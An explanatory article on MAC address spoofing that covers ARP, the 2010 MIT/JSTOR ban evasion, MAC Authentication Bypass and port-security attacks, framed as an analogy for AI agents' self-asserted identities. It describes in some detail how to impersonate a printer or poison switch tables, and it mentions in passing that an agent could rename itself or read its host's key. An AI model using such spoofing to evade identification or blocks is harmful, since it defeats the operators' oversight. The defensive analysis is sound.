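# Can an identifier that software can change be trusted? MAC address spoofing and the identity claims of AI agents

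## What a MAC address is, and how an identifier differs from proof of identity

A media access control address, or MAC address, is a number that identifies one network adapter on a local network. Ethernet, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth adapters all have one. The manufacturer stores it in the adapter's memory, so engineers call the stored number the burned-in address. Devices on a local network put MAC addresses on the data they send each other so that it reaches the right machine, and some networks also use the address to decide which devices to let in. But ordinary software can make an adapter use a different address, often with a single command.

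AI agents raise a similar difficulty. An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. Agents now present names, labels and published descriptions to people, websites and other agents, and often the agent or the person running it wrote them. Each of these is an identifier, a value that distinguishes one device, account or agent from another. An identifier is self-asserted if others accept it only because its bearer states it. The MAC address is the older example, and it is simple enough to explain in full.

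### The parts of the address

A MAC address usually has 48 bits, written as six pairs of hexadecimal digits, with each pair representing eight bits, or one octet. In *IANA Considerations and IETF Protocol and Documentation Usage for IEEE 802 Parameters*, Eastlake, Abley and Li explain that the IEEE Registration Authority, the numbering office of an engineering standards body, assigns a prefix to a company, and the company fills in the remaining bits. The authority took over this job from Xerox in 1986. A prefix is 24, 28 or 36 bits long, which lets the company number about 16.8 million, about 1 million or 4,096 adapters, respectively.

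The last two bits of the first octet have special meanings. The last bit is 0 for the address of a single adapter and 1 for the address of a group. If the bit before it, called the universal/local bit, is 0, the address is universally administered, and the owner of the prefix controls it. If that bit is 1, the address is locally administered, so whoever runs the local network may choose it, and the owner of a matching prefix has no special authority over it.

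The address 00-00-5E-00-53-2A comes from a block that Eastlake and colleagues set aside for examples. Its prefix, 00-00-5E, belongs to IANA, the body that keeps the internet's number registries. The first octet, 00, is 00000000 in binary, which marks this as the universally administered address of a single adapter. The device part, 00-53-2A, is 21,290 in decimal, one of the 16.8 million values that IANA can assign under its prefix. Changing the first octet to 02, or 00000010 in binary, sets the universal/local bit to 1. The prefix then no longer identifies IANA or any other issuer, meaning a party that assigns an identifier or vouches for it.

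### Why adapters have unique numbers

On the experimental Ethernet at Xerox, addresses were eight bits long, and people set them by hand on each machine. Dalal and Printis (1981), in *48-bit Absolute Internet and Ethernet Host Numbers*, called the long, unique numbers that followed a "radical departure" from earlier practice. Reed (2006), in *use of MAC addresses*, recalled the reasoning at Xerox's research centre that networks are "transient collections of devices" and that it takes very little to guarantee each device a unique number. With unique numbers, a person could move a machine to another network without checking whether its number was free.

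MAC addresses were therefore meant to show which machine had sent a message and which should receive it. Henry and Lee (2025), in *Randomized and Changing Media Access Control (MAC) Addresses*, write that identifying the user of a device was "clearly not the intent". They also point out that early networks ran over cables, so an attacker first had to get physical access to a cable. Wi-Fi uses the same kind of address but doesn't require that access.

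### How switches, ARP and routers use it

A device on a local network sends data in frames, short packages whose header holds a destination MAC address and a source MAC address. The network's cables run into a switch, which uses a table to choose the socket, or port, each frame should leave through. wires-se's *mac learning basics* (2023) prints such a table from a Linux machine, with two entries that place 02:11:11:11:00:00 behind port eth0 and 02:22:22:22:00:00 behind port eth1. The switch therefore sends a frame for 02:11:11:11:00:00 through eth0 alone. If the table has no entry for a destination, the switch floods the frame, sending a copy out of every port except the one it arrived on. The machine with the matching address accepts its copy, and the rest normally ignore theirs.

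The switch builds this table itself from the source addresses of the frames it receives. When a frame from 02:11:11:11:00:00 arrives on eth0, the switch records that address against eth0. According to the University of Aberdeen's *Ethernet Bridges & Switches*, it does this for every frame, even if an older entry for the address still exists. This keeps the network working when somebody moves a cable to another socket. It also means that if a second machine, on eth1, sends a frame with the same source address, the switch will send that address's traffic to eth1 until the rightful machine next sends a frame.

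Most programs reach other machines by IP address, the number that routers use to carry traffic across the internet. A machine therefore needs a way to find which MAC address goes with an IP address on its own network, and the Address Resolution Protocol, or ARP, provides one. Plummer (1982), in *An Ethernet Address Resolution Protocol*, works through the exchange with two machines, X and Y:

1. X has data for Y's IP address, but no MAC address for Y in its table. It broadcasts a request to every machine on the cable. The request contains X's own IP and MAC addresses and the IP address of Y.
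2. Y finds its own IP address in the request. It stores the pairing of X's two addresses and sends its MAC address directly back to X.
3. X stores the pairing for Y, and its next attempt to send the data succeeds.

Neither machine checks what the other has sent. If the table already has an entry for the sender's IP address, Plummer's design replaces the old MAC address with the new one, which helps the network recover quickly after a machine moves. Plummer worried that hardware or software faults could create wrong entries, but assumed that "hosts don't transmit information about anyone other than themselves". An attacker on the same network breaks that assumption by sending an ARP message that pairs the router's IP address with the attacker's MAC address. Machines that accept the message then send their outgoing traffic to the attacker. Operating systems have since tightened the rules to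 different degrees. Linux, for instance, ignores replies to requests it didn't send, but still updates its table from other machines' requests.

A router removes the header of each frame it receives and writes a new one for the next link, as Henry and Lee explain, so the sender's MAC address does not travel beyond the local network in the header. A distant website never receives the address unless software has copied it into another field, as one older method of creating IPv6 addresses did. MAC addresses are therefore useful mainly to whoever runs the local network.

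### How software replaces the factory address

Plummer also wrote that Ethernet addresses are "supposed to be unique and fixed for all time". The address in the adapter's memory may stay fixed, but other machines receive only the address in the frame, which the sending computer's operating system writes.

When Linux builds an Ethernet header, its code, by Biro, van Kempen and colleagues, copies the source address from a value in the computer's main memory. The driver, the software that controls the adapter, normally sets this value to the burned-in address initially. Another function in the same file overwrites the value on request. It first checks that the new value is valid as the address of a single adapter and that the connection is down, unless the driver allows changes while the connection is running. It does not compare the new value with the burned-in address. According to a comment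 in the file, most real devices need a further step so that the adapter also accepts incoming frames for the new address.

Huang (2010), in *Find MAC address stored in NIC firmware*, changed the address of a network card whose memory chip held 00:11:0a:56:81:b0. After one command assigned an address ending in ff, the system reported the new address, but a dump of the chip still showed the original. Windows also distinguishes the two. Microsoft's *OID_802_3_PERMANENT_ADDRESS* is the address in the hardware, and *OID_802_3_CURRENT_ADDRESS* is the one in use. On Linux, a change by Kubecek (2019), in *ip link*, makes a standard command show the permanent address whenever it differs from the current one. Someone using the computer can therefore discover the substitution, but the switch at the other end of the cable can't, because it receives only the source field.

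The universal/local bit is no safeguard either. ManKier's *macchanger* documents a Linux tool that can set a chosen or random address and later restore the original. One option sets the bit to 0 so that a random address looks burned-in. The sender's software writes this bit along with all the others, so the bit shows only what the sender chose.

There are good reasons to change a MAC address. One physical computer can run several virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. Each needs a MAC address, and because it has no factory-made adapter, the software that runs the virtual machines assigns one. Some internet providers register a customer's MAC address, and some software licences work only on a machine with a particular address, so a person who replaces a broken adapter may give the new one the old one's address. Phones change their addresses to make tracking harder. Raspberry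 Pi, a maker of small computers, publishes instructions for setting the address on its products.

### Identification, authentication and authorisation

A hotel guest gives a name at the desk, shows a passport, and receives a key that opens only room 12. Giving the name is identification, which means stating who one is. Checking the passport is authentication, which means testing that claim against evidence. The party that tests the claim and must decide whether to accept it is called the verifier. Handing over the key is authorisation, the decision about what the guest may do.

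A network that admits any device whose MAC address is on a list authorises the device without verifying its identity. Henry and Lee describe a sounder arrangement, in which a login server uses the address as a "first pointer" to the device's identity and then verifies further. An attacker with a false address would still have to pass that further check. Wi-Fi access points afterwards use the address to look up whether a device has completed authentication and which encryption key belongs to it, but copying the address does not give an attacker the key.

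That key is a credential, which lets its holder prove a claim. Many stronger credentials depend on public-key signatures. The holder's software generates two linked numbers, a private key that the holder keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The holder uses the private key to sign a message, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature fits that message. Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature from the public key alone. The holder can therefore prove they have the private key without revealing it, whereas anyone who sees a MAC address in use can copy it.

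A valid signature doesn't by itself identify the signer. A certificate addresses this with a statement, signed by an issuer, that a public key belongs to a particular person, company or device. Some manufacturers install a key and a certificate in each device at the factory. The verifier still has to trust the issuer, and the certificate is no more reliable than the checks the issuer made before signing it.

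Someone who cannot forge a signature may still record a signed message and send it again. This is called a replay, and the signature on the repeated message is still valid. To prevent it, a verifier can send a new random number each time and require a signature on that number, or refuse messages that are too old or that it has seen before.

A bearer token is a secret string that gives access to whoever presents it. Websites use these tokens to keep visitors logged in, and programs use them to call online services. The verifier checks that the string is valid but does not check who is presenting it, so a thief with a copy has the same access as the rightful holder until the token expires or its issuer cancels it.

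### Agents, operators and hosts

With an AI agent, it is less obvious whose identity a credential proves. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and answers for it, and the host is the machine and system software on which it runs. Suppose a travel company (the operator) runs a booking agent on a rented server (the host), using an outside developer's model. A valid signature from a key on that server shows that something with access to the key signed the message. The signer could be the booking agent, another program on the server, or the same agent after the company has switched models. A certificate in the company's name identifies who answers for the agent, but not which model chose the action. If the agent can edit files on its host, it may also be able to change its own name or read the private key.

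People may change identifiers to impersonate someone else or to discard their own, and a defence against one may be useless against the other. Spoofing means presenting a false identifier. It becomes impersonation when the identifier belongs to someone else, as when a laptop copies the MAC address of a printer that the network admits. Discarding an identifier means replacing one's own with a new one, to escape its history or to protect privacy. A laptop that an administrator has blocked may return with a random address, and an agent with a bad record may return under a new name. Signatures help against impersonation because the impostor lacks the private key. They do not stop anyone from discarding an identifier, since generating a new key pair takes a fraction of a second. A block works only if new identifiers are hard to get, or if verifiers give newcomers little access until they have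 earned more.

Four questions apply to any identifier, whether a number in a network frame or an agent's name. The answers here are for the MAC address.

1. Who can write it? The manufacturer writes the stored value. Anyone with administrator rights on the machine can write the value that goes out on the network.
2. What does the verifier check it against? An ordinary switch checks it against nothing. A network with a list of admitted devices compares it with the list, and a copied address passes.
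3. What does a copy cost, and what does a fresh one cost? Wi-Fi usually leaves MAC addresses unencrypted, and as Henry and Lee note, any compatible device within range can read them. A copy costs a little listening and one command, and a fresh address costs the command alone.
4. What can the verifier conclude about the holder? Some machine on the local network is using this number now. If the number is the burned-in one, its prefix also points to the company that holds that block of addresses. Neither fact is evidence of who is using the machine or what they mean to do.

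## MIT, 2010: blocking one laptop by its MAC address

In the autumn of 2010, someone was using a laptop on the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) network to download articles in bulk from JSTOR, an online archive of academic journals. MIT banned the laptop's MAC address to keep it off the network. Within a week the laptop was back, with a MAC address that differed only in the last digit.

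Two long documents cover the events. Abelson, Diamond and colleagues (2013) reviewed MIT's conduct in *Report to the President*, which MIT's president had requested. The *Superseding Indictment* (2012), filed in the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, contains the prosecution's allegations against Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist. The case ended without a trial after Swartz died in January 2013, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2014).

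### How a guest got online

Anyone could walk onto the campus, plug in a computer and register as a visitor. The computer first requested an IP address from an MIT server, sending its MAC address and a client name, a label that the computer's owner can choose. If the computer was new to the network, the visitor then entered a name and an email address on a web page. Visitors could use the network for up to 14 days a year. *Towards a biography of Aaron Swartz* (Akmut, 2020) reproduces a defence filing in which an MIT network manager sums up the policy as "No identity verification". A registered guest could also read JSTOR, because JSTOR accepted any computer whose IP address began with 18, as MIT's addresses did.

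MIT therefore had four identifiers for each guest computer, all self-asserted. The visitor typed two, and the computer sent the other two.

### The first ban

At 10:46 p.m. on 24 September, a guest registered as "Gary Host" with the client name "ghost-laptop" and the MAC address 00:23:5a:73:5f:fb. Between 5 p.m. on 25 September and 4 a.m. on 26 September, JSTOR sent MIT more than 450,000 articles from 560 journals, enough to overload a JSTOR server. JSTOR blocked the laptop's IP address, 18.55.6.215. The downloads resumed from 18.55.6.216, and on 26 September JSTOR blocked every address beginning with 18.55.6.

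JSTOR could act only on IP addresses, since a MAC address does not travel past the first router. MIT's staff could block the MAC address itself, and on 27 September they cancelled the guest registration and barred 00:23:5a:73:5f:fb from obtaining another IP address. Normally MIT would have emailed a warning, which almost always ended the problem, but this guest had given an address at Mailinator, a disposable email service, and MIT could not reach anyone through it. According to Abelson and colleagues, staff expected the ban to be enough of a deterrent. The MIT Libraries told JSTOR that because the downloader was a visitor, "we believe that it will not recur".

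According to the server's logs, which Akmut also reproduces, the laptop was still requesting an IP address under its old MAC address on 29 and 30 September. At 10:20:07 a.m. on 2 October, "ghost-laptop" appeared in the log with the MAC address 00:23:5a:73:5f:fc. Thirty seconds later, the registration database had a new entry for "Gary Host". MIT's system treated the laptop as a new computer, so the ban no longer blocked it.

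Prosecutors alleged that Swartz had "spoofed" the address. The Digital Media Law Project's *The Impact of "Aaron's Law" on Aaron Swartz's Case* questions whether the new address was false, since no law or technical rule requires a computer to keep its original address. But it treats the change as better evidence of intent than the earlier change of IP address, because restarting a computer can give it a new IP address, whereas somebody had to change this MAC address on purpose. There is no sign that the laptop's user wanted to impersonate another machine's owner. The user was discarding a blocked identifier, which is easier than impersonation because any unused address will do.

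### October and after

On 8 October a second computer, an Apple MacBook, registered under the name "Grace Host". The next day the downloads started again and brought down several JSTOR servers. The requests seemed to come from thousands of machines. JSTOR distinguished its visitors with a cookie, a value that it created, stored in the visitor's browser and read back on later requests. The visitor's computer could delete the cookie. The downloading program did so after each article, so JSTOR issued a new one and counted a new machine. Abelson and colleagues write that only one machine was responsible, but according to the indictment the laptop and the MacBook worked together.

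MIT banned more MAC addresses after this episode. The laptop registered again as 00:4c:e5:a0:c7:55 on 22 October and as 00:4c:e5:a0:c7:56 on 28 November. The first octet, 00, marked both addresses as factory-assigned, but no manufacturer owned the prefix 00:4c:e5 at the time, so MIT could have detected that they were invented by looking up the prefix in the public registry. The same check would have passed 00:23:5a:73:5f:fc, whose prefix was consistent with an Acer laptop. It would also pass the invented addresses today, because maclookup.app's *MAC Address Lookup* lists 00:4c:e5 as registered to a Chinese telecom company since September 2023.

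The guest also found a way to avoid the ban without changing the MAC address. MIT enforced both registration and the ban at the server that gave out IP addresses. A computer manually set to use an unused MIT IP address never contacted that server, so it avoided both. By January the laptop was using two such addresses, 18.55.6.240 and 18.55.7.240. MIT has no record of when the switch happened.

Stamos (2013), in *The Truth about Aaron Swartz's "Crime"*, wrote that he had never seen a network this open in twelve years of security work. He was the defence's expert witness and was arguing for Swartz, but MIT's own review also calls the network "very open". A stricter network might have caught the hand-typed IP addresses, but it would have done no better against the changed MAC address if it also relied on the number the laptop sent.

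### What linked the registrations

MIT's records contain five guest registrations from the two computers.

| Registered in 2010 | Guest name | Email address | Client name | MAC address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September | Gary Host | ghost@mailinator.com | ghost-laptop | 00:23:5a:73:5f:fb |
| 2 October | Gary Host | ghost42@mailinator.com | ghost-laptop | 00:23:5a:73:5f:fc |
| 8 October | Grace Host | ghost42@mailinator.com | ghost-macbook | 00:17:f2:2c:b0:74 |
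| 22 October | Grace Host | ghost42@mailinator.com | ghost-laptop | 00:4c:e5:a0:c7:55 |
| 28 November | Grace Host | ghost42@mailinator.com | ghost-laptop | 00:4c:e5:a0:c7:56 |

Abelson and colleagues conclude that the first two rows describe one machine, because the client names are identical and the MAC addresses nearly so. The client name is the only machine identifier that connects those rows to the last two, since the new MAC addresses look nothing like the old ones. MIT staff were more cautious in October 2010. A library manager told JSTOR that the signs pointed to the September guest, but that MIT did not have enough information "to follow the trail completely".

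All of these clues were self-asserted too, and they were useful only because the guest changed one identifier and left others alone. When the U.S. Secret Service asked for records in January 2011, MIT's staff searched the server logs for the word "ghost". If the guest had renamed the laptop, which is no harder than changing its MAC address, that search would have missed it. Replacing all four identifiers together would have left nothing in the registration records to connect one visit with the next.

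Resemblance can also point to the wrong person. The address 00:23:5a:73:5f:fc may well be the burned-in address of someone else's adapter from the same manufacturer. If MIT had banned neighbouring addresses as a precaution, it could have locked out a stranger. The repeated client name and the odd email address make coincidence very unlikely here, but anyone who knew those details could have copied them to cast suspicion on the first guest.

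The two main documents give different dates for the last row. Prosecutors wrote that the address changed to 00:4c:e5:a0:c7:56 on 6 January 2011, while MIT's review dates that registration to 28 November 2010. The discrepancy arose because the database entry was created on 28 November and last modified on 6 January. The November date is therefore the better one for the registration. Prosecutors also left out the address ending in 55 and counted the January change as only the second.

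### Following the cable

The downloader worked more slowly after October, and JSTOR did not notice the downloads until 26 December. MIT's library staff were on holiday and did not read JSTOR's messages until 3 January. At about 3 a.m. on 4 January, MIT's security staff asked the network engineers to find the exact location of the computer at the reported IP address. Five hours later, an engineer opened a wiring closet in the basement of Building 16 and found a cable running from a network switch to the laptop, which was under a cardboard box.

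In September and October MIT had traced the downloads to Building 16 but no further. In a filing that Akmut reproduces, prosecutors wrote that by January MIT had better network tools and could trace the IP address to a particular switch. The laptop's owner had chosen that IP address by hand and the MAC address was invented, but the trace still worked because the network had to deliver the articles through the laptop's own cable. A switch's table links each MAC address to a port, whether the address is real or invented. The owner could choose the address but had to move the cable to change the port.

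MIT had located the laptop but still did not know whose it was, so police took fingerprints from it, and MIT's staff installed a camera and left the machine running. MIT learned that the owner was Swartz only after his arrest on 6 January.

The evidence from the cable also ended once someone unplugged it. On 6 January a person removed the laptop from the closet, and a monitoring program emailed an engineer that the port was inactive. Staff had been watching the laptop's IP address, but the network gave that address to another user in the building, which confused the search for a while. They found the laptop through its MAC address, still 00:4c:e5:a0:c7:56, which appeared in MIT's logs in one building and then in the student centre. This self-asserted identifier helped the search only because nobody had changed it again, which would have taken a few seconds.

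By then the laptop had copied a large part of JSTOR's archive, though the sources give different totals. Abelson and colleagues count more than 4.3 million downloads between late November and 6 January. The indictment gives "over two million" for November and December. Both figures can be true, because the periods differ and "over two million" is only a minimum. Adding the September and October downloads to the 4.3 million gives nearly 4.8 million. That matches the total in the first indictment of 2011, according to The Tech's *Swartz indicted for JSTOR theft* (2011). The libraries' annual statistics suggest a little more, about 5.1 million extra downloads in 2010 alone.

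### The cost to everyone else

Since the guest could easily get a new address, blocking one address at a time did not work, and JSTOR turned to blocking groups of addresses. In September, it blocked more than 250 IP addresses to stop one laptop. Any researcher using one of those addresses also lost access.

The two documents also differ on when JSTOR restored access. The timeline in MIT's review gives 27 September, while prosecutors gave 29 September. The later date looks right. Abelson and colleagues write that JSTOR lifted the block because the libraries had assured it that the downloading would not recur, and the defence filing dates an email with the same wording to 29 September.

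JSTOR cut off all of MIT from about 11:15 p.m. on 9 October until 12 October, so nobody at the university could use JSTOR through its network. This stopped the downloads after about 8,000 articles. But the block could only be temporary, because MIT was a paying subscriber and both sides wanted the service back. Once JSTOR restored access, the laptop could connect to it again.

A third block, in December, cut off other users but did not stop the laptop. JSTOR blocked a range of addresses in Building 16 but deliberately left 18.55.6.240 open, and moved it to a separate server that returned strings of zeros and meaningless articles to keep the downloader busy. But the laptop was also using 18.55.7.240, which was outside the blocked range, and it kept downloading real articles through that address without JSTOR realising.

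The lasting fix was to stop accepting an MIT address as proof that a reader was entitled to use JSTOR. From 10 January 2011, readers needed an MIT certificate, which the system checked against the university's staff and student records. MIT had been ready to introduce this in October, but JSTOR asked for time to add an explanation to its website. The two agreed to wait until after the winter holiday, and most of the downloading happened in the meantime.

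Under the new system, guests could no longer read JSTOR on their own computers and had to use certain machines in the libraries. MIT's libraries estimate that, excluding the bulk downloads, JSTOR use at the university fell from about 229,000 articles in 2010 to 126,000 in 2011. Abelson and colleagues think it plausible that the stricter access rules caused the drop.

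## Letting printers and phones onto a network by MAC address

MIT's ban in 2010 used a list of blocked addresses, so any new address got past it. A list of allowed addresses is harder to get past, because an invented address will almost never be on it. An intruder has to impersonate an accepted device by copying its address. Both methods are called MAC filtering. Many organisations admit printers, desk phones and other equipment by address because these devices can't log in.

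One common way to admit devices by MAC address on wired office networks is MAC Authentication Bypass (MAB). It bypasses 802.1X, a standard that requires a device to present a password or certificate before the network accepts its traffic. *MAC Authentication Bypass* (2007), a guide from Cisco, a large maker of network switches, explains that most printers, IP phones and fax machines lacked the software for this login but still needed a connection. Some older Cisco switches had used a text file of addresses. MAB put the list on a central server and used it as a fallback when a device did not respond to 802.1X. Cisco had already stopped recommending that Wi-Fi devices be admitted by MAC address, because the threat was greater on wireless networks.

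### How the switch admits a printer

Cisco's *MAC Authentication Bypass Deployment Guide* sets out the sequence, here with a printer as the device:

1. Someone plugs the printer in, and the switch detects that the port is up. It blocks the printer's ordinary traffic and sends a request for an 802.1X identity.
2. The printer does not respond. The switch waits 30 seconds and repeats the request, up to two times.
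3. After the last wait, the switch accepts a single frame from the printer, reads the source MAC address and discards the frame.
4. The switch sends the address to an authentication server, which looks for it in a list.
5. If the address is on the list, the server returns an acceptance and the switch opens the port. The server can also name a network segment for the printer. If the address is not on the list, the port stays closed or the switch moves it to a guest segment, perhaps with internet access only.

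A segment here is a virtual local area network (VLAN). Switches keep each segment's traffic separate even when segments share cables, and a router between segments can restrict what passes.

The default delay in step 2 is 90 seconds, which is the 30-second wait multiplied by the number of repeats plus one (2 + 1). Cisco's *Configuring IEEE 802.1x Port-Based Authentication*, a chapter of the manual for the newer Catalyst 9300 switches, also gives defaults of two repeats and 30 seconds, and leaves MAB off until an administrator enables it. Step 3 has no time limit, so a printer that sends nothing can wait indefinitely. Some devices stop requesting an IP address before the 90 seconds are over, so most of Cisco's customers shorten the delay, which can go as low as two seconds. They can also set the switch to try MAB first.

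The request in step 4 looks like a login. For a device with the address 00-18-F8-09-CF-D7, the switch sends the username 0018f809cfd7 and an encrypted password, which is also 0018f809cfd7. Another field repeats the address, unencrypted. If administrators store these addresses as ordinary user accounts in Microsoft's Active Directory, its password rules may reject them because the password matches the username. Cisco's switches also label MAB requests so the server can refuse anyone who types a MAC address as the username and password in some other login.

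Once the port is open, the switch accepts frames only from the address that passed. By default, a second address on the same port counts as a security violation.

### A laptop with the printer's address

Suppose 00-18-F8-09-CF-D7, Cisco's sample address, belongs to a printer in an office corridor. The server has the address on its list and assigns the printer to a segment for printers. A visitor with a laptop wants to use that segment.

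The visitor first needs the printer's address. The printer sends it to every machine on the segment in its ARP requests. Cardenas (2003), in *MAC Spoofing*, describes attackers using a program that records local traffic to collect permitted addresses. Many printers also show the address on a label or in a settings menu, so someone standing next to the machine may be able to read it without connecting to anything.

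The visitor sets the laptop to use the printer's address and turns off its 802.1X software, because if that software responded, the switch would require a proper login. The visitor unplugs the printer and plugs the laptop into the same socket. The switch closes the printer's session and starts again from step 1. After 90 seconds without a response, it reads the source address of the laptop's next frame and sends 0018f809cfd7 to the server. The server finds the entry and assigns the laptop to the printer segment.

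The server is working as designed when it admits the laptop, because it checks only whether the address is on the list. The laptop doesn't need anything that only the printer has. Cisco acknowledges in its deployment guide that "MAB can be defeated by spoofing the MAC address of a valid device." Limiting each port to one address doesn't help, because the laptop uses only one.

Repeating MAB later for a connected device does not detect a change of machine either, though it can catch an address that an administrator has since removed from the list. According to Cisco, the switch resends the address it stored the first time and does not read a new frame. If the printer connects through a hub or a desk phone, the switch may not detect that someone has unplugged it. In that case, the session stays open until a timer ends it, and a laptop with the same address could take over the session without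 any lookup.

The way an organisation builds its list can make an intruder's job easier. Cisco suggests that administrators who have no inventory can admit every address with a particular manufacturer's prefix, if the manufacturer uses that prefix for only one class of device. An intruder then doesn't need to find a real printer, because any address with that prefix will be accepted. Administrators can also build the list from the addresses already in use on the network, but it will then include any stranger's device connected at the time. Cisco warns that no automated method can tell which devices belong to the company, so somebody has to compare the results with purchase records or another inventory.

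### Port security and the attacks of 2011

Port security is an older switch feature that restricts which MAC addresses can send frames through a port. In the setting Cisco recommended for ordinary office ports, the switch accepts one address per port and learns it from the first frame. It reports a violation if another address appears on that port, or if an address it has tied to one protected port appears on another protected port in the same segment. The second condition seems to prevent anyone from impersonating a machine that is already connected.

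*Media Access Control Address Spoofing Attacks against Port Security* (Buhr, Lindskog and colleagues, 2011), a USENIX security workshop paper, showed that the protection fails when a segment covers several switches. Each switch keeps its own table of protected addresses. In the paper's simplest attack, the attacker and an ordinary computer connect to one switch, a server connects to another, and a third switch joins the two. Port security is on for the ports that serve computers but off for the links between switches, which was the usual arrangement.

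1. The computer broadcasts an ARP request for the server's MAC address, and the server replies. The first switch records the server's address against the link that leads to the other switches. This is an ordinary, unprotected entry.
2. The attacker, whose port has no protected address yet, sends a copy of the reply with the server's MAC address as its source.
3. The first switch ties the server's address to the attacker's port. The new entry is a protected one, so it overrides the ordinary entry. There is no violation, because the server's own protected entry exists only on the second switch.
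4. The first switch now delivers to the attacker whatever its other machines send to the server.

Port security made this attack easier because it stops the server's frames from replacing the protected entry. Without port security, the server's next frame to reach the first switch would correct the table, and the attacker would have to keep sending false frames.

Port security also helped with a second attack, in which someone with access to ports on both outer switches relays the traffic in both directions and can read or alter it. A third attack does the same from two ports on one switch, when the two victims are on two other switches. Port security had no effect on this attack.

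The attacks fail if the victim is on the attacker's own switch, because the second rule then works and the switch reports a violation. With machines spread evenly over two switches, an attacker in the simplest arrangement can impersonate about half of them, so choosing a victim blindly has a 50% chance of causing a violation. With three switches the chance falls to 33%. Buhr and colleagues suggest ways to improve the odds, such as measuring response times, since each extra switch adds a small delay. They mention experiments on two Cisco models but give no success rates. On some older software the ordinary entry blocked the new one, and they had to keep sending false frames until the old one expired.

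Each remedy that Buhr and colleagues considered had a drawback. Turning on port security for the links between switches stops the attacks, but a single violation could then cut off a large part of the network. A switch can also keep a protected address after someone unplugs the cable, which makes it harder for an attacker to clear their own address and register another, but an administrator must then step in whenever a computer moves. Buhr and colleagues preferred to separate devices by trust and role and, where possible, to confine each segment to one switch. The *Network Infrastructure Security Guide* from the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, likewise describes port security as difficult to manage and 802.1X as more robust.

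The paper did not test MAB, and Cisco advises against using port security with it because MAB already limits each port to one address. But any rule that compares addresses on only one switch will miss a duplicate on another switch, whichever feature applies the rule.

### Checks that go beyond the address

Device profiling checks whether a device matches the expected profile for its type. A printer and a Windows laptop request IP addresses in slightly different ways, offer different services and communicate with different machines. The City of New Orleans' *IEEE 802.1X Port-Based Network Access Control*, a standard for the city's own networks that took effect in 2026, requires a matching profile as well as a registered MAC address. The city's systems must repeat the profiling every 24 hours to detect spoofing, and must quarantine any device that doesn't match.

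Most of this evidence still comes from the device. A laptop can copy the way a printer requests an IP address as well as its MAC address, although this takes more knowledge and effort. The extra copying may be unnecessary. smcnutt, a contributor to Cisco's support forum, found that a computer that sends no identifying details can gain access with the address of a device the network has already profiled, because the system still has the old profile and receives nothing that contradicts it. Profiles can also be wrong without an attack. alal (2025), an administrator on the same forum, reported that Windows machines fell back to MAB after failed logins and that the profiling system identified an affected address as a printer. This is a single report without a confirmed cause.

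Profiling is more effective when it continues after a device is admitted. An intruder who scans the network for file servers is not behaving like a printer, and the switches carry that traffic whatever the laptop's software puts in its other messages. To stay unnoticed, the intruder would have to behave mostly like a printer. But if checks are 24 hours apart, the intruder may have plenty of time to do other things before the next one.

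Location checks use information that the device's software cannot change. When a switch sends a device's MAC address to the server, it adds its own IP address and the port number. An administrator can use these to admit the printer's address only from the corridor socket. MIT's engineers relied on the same kind of evidence when they followed the cable to the laptop in the closet. A location rule would stop a visitor who copied the address and plugged in at an empty desk, but not the visitor in the corridor who used the printer's own socket. Someone also has to update the rule whenever a phone or printer moves.

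A duplicate address is another clue to spoofing. If a laptop uses the printer's address while the printer is still connected, the switches can detect the address in two places from their port records. By default, Cisco's Catalyst 9300 refuses an address that it has already authenticated on another of its ports. An administrator can allow moves instead, which is convenient for people who carry equipment between desks. The switch then ends the first session and checks the address again at the new port, so the laptop passes and the printer loses its connection.

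A duplicate shows that something is wrong but not which device is genuine. If the laptop connects while the printer is off, a switch that refuses duplicates will later block the printer. The corridor visitor unplugs the printer first, so there is no duplicate. Some switches can alert an administrator when the MAC address on a port changes. *S 4.206 Protection of switch ports*, an entry in an older catalogue of security measures, recommends this option for detecting attacks, but it would not help here because the address on the port stays the same. The switch can record that the link went down and came back, and the laptop cannot erase that record, but restarting the printer would leave the same record.

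Restricted segments limit what a device can reach without establishing which device it is, so they remain useful after every identity check has failed. The New Orleans standard gives registered printers, audiovisual equipment and building systems such as lifts their own segments. If the router allows the printer segment to exchange traffic only with a print server, the laptop in the corridor can reach that server and little else. The laptop cannot change this by sending a different address in its frames, unless it copies one from a device with wider access.

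### Why organisations still use it

No reliable survey from 2025 or 2026 measures how many networks or devices rely on MAB, but there is good evidence that it remains in official use. The *Layer 2 Switch Security Requirements Guide* (2026) from DISA, the agency that runs the US military's networks, has a device authentication rule that covers printers and internet phones. Under the requirements as republished on the website Cyber Trackr, MAB "must be configured" on ports for devices that cannot use 802.1X. New Orleans forbids password-based 802.1X logins but requires MAB for equipment that cannot use certificates, along with monitoring and a restricted network segment.

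These organisations know that a MAC address is easy to copy. They support MAB partly because of the equipment they have. In 2007 Cisco wrote that "There will always be wired devices that do not support 802.1x", and the New Orleans standard still has a category for legacy systems. An office can replace an old printer, but a lift controller or hospital equipment may have many years of service left. Replacing it only to improve the network login would be expensive.

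MAB also looks better when compared with an open port. Without it, an administrator might exempt the printer's port from any check, and a visitor could then plug in a laptop without changing its MAC address. MAB stops people who connect the wrong device by accident or who don't know how to copy an address. It also gives administrators a record of which address used which port and when. Before MAB, Cisco's switches could put all devices without 802.1X into one guest segment, but that gave a company printer and a stranger's laptop the same access.

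MAB saves less work than it may seem to, because someone has to add each new device to the list and remove the old ones. If a printer's address stays on the list after the printer is scrapped, it is convenient to copy, since the real printer will never connect and create a duplicate. Khan (2022), in *Implementing Scalable Security for Devices Without 802.1x Support*, calls MAB difficult to maintain and proposes automating the work, with profiling to test what a device is and automatic rules to limit what it can reach.

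The best argument for MAB is that weak identification is acceptable where little is at stake. If a copied address gives access only to a print server, an organisation may reasonably decide that stronger checks would cost more than the likely damage. This argument depends on access being restricted, and Khan writes that devices admitted through MAB often have unrestricted access to the network. In that case, an intruder who copies a printer's address can reach as much of the network as an employee's computer can.

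More recent evidence also suggests that many networks are poorly separated. Palo Alto Networks' *2025 Report Exposes Widespread Device Security Risks* (2025) covers more than 27 million devices on the networks of 1,803 business customers, and classes 77.74% of the networks as poorly segmented. A network gets that label if ordinary computers and connected equipment, such as cameras, share a part of it and neither group makes up more than 55% of the devices. The company sells security products and studied its own customers, so the figure may not represent businesses in general. It also doesn't show how many devices used MAB, or whether other rules limited the traffic between them. Still, the figure is a reason to check that an admitted printer can reach very little, rather than assume so.

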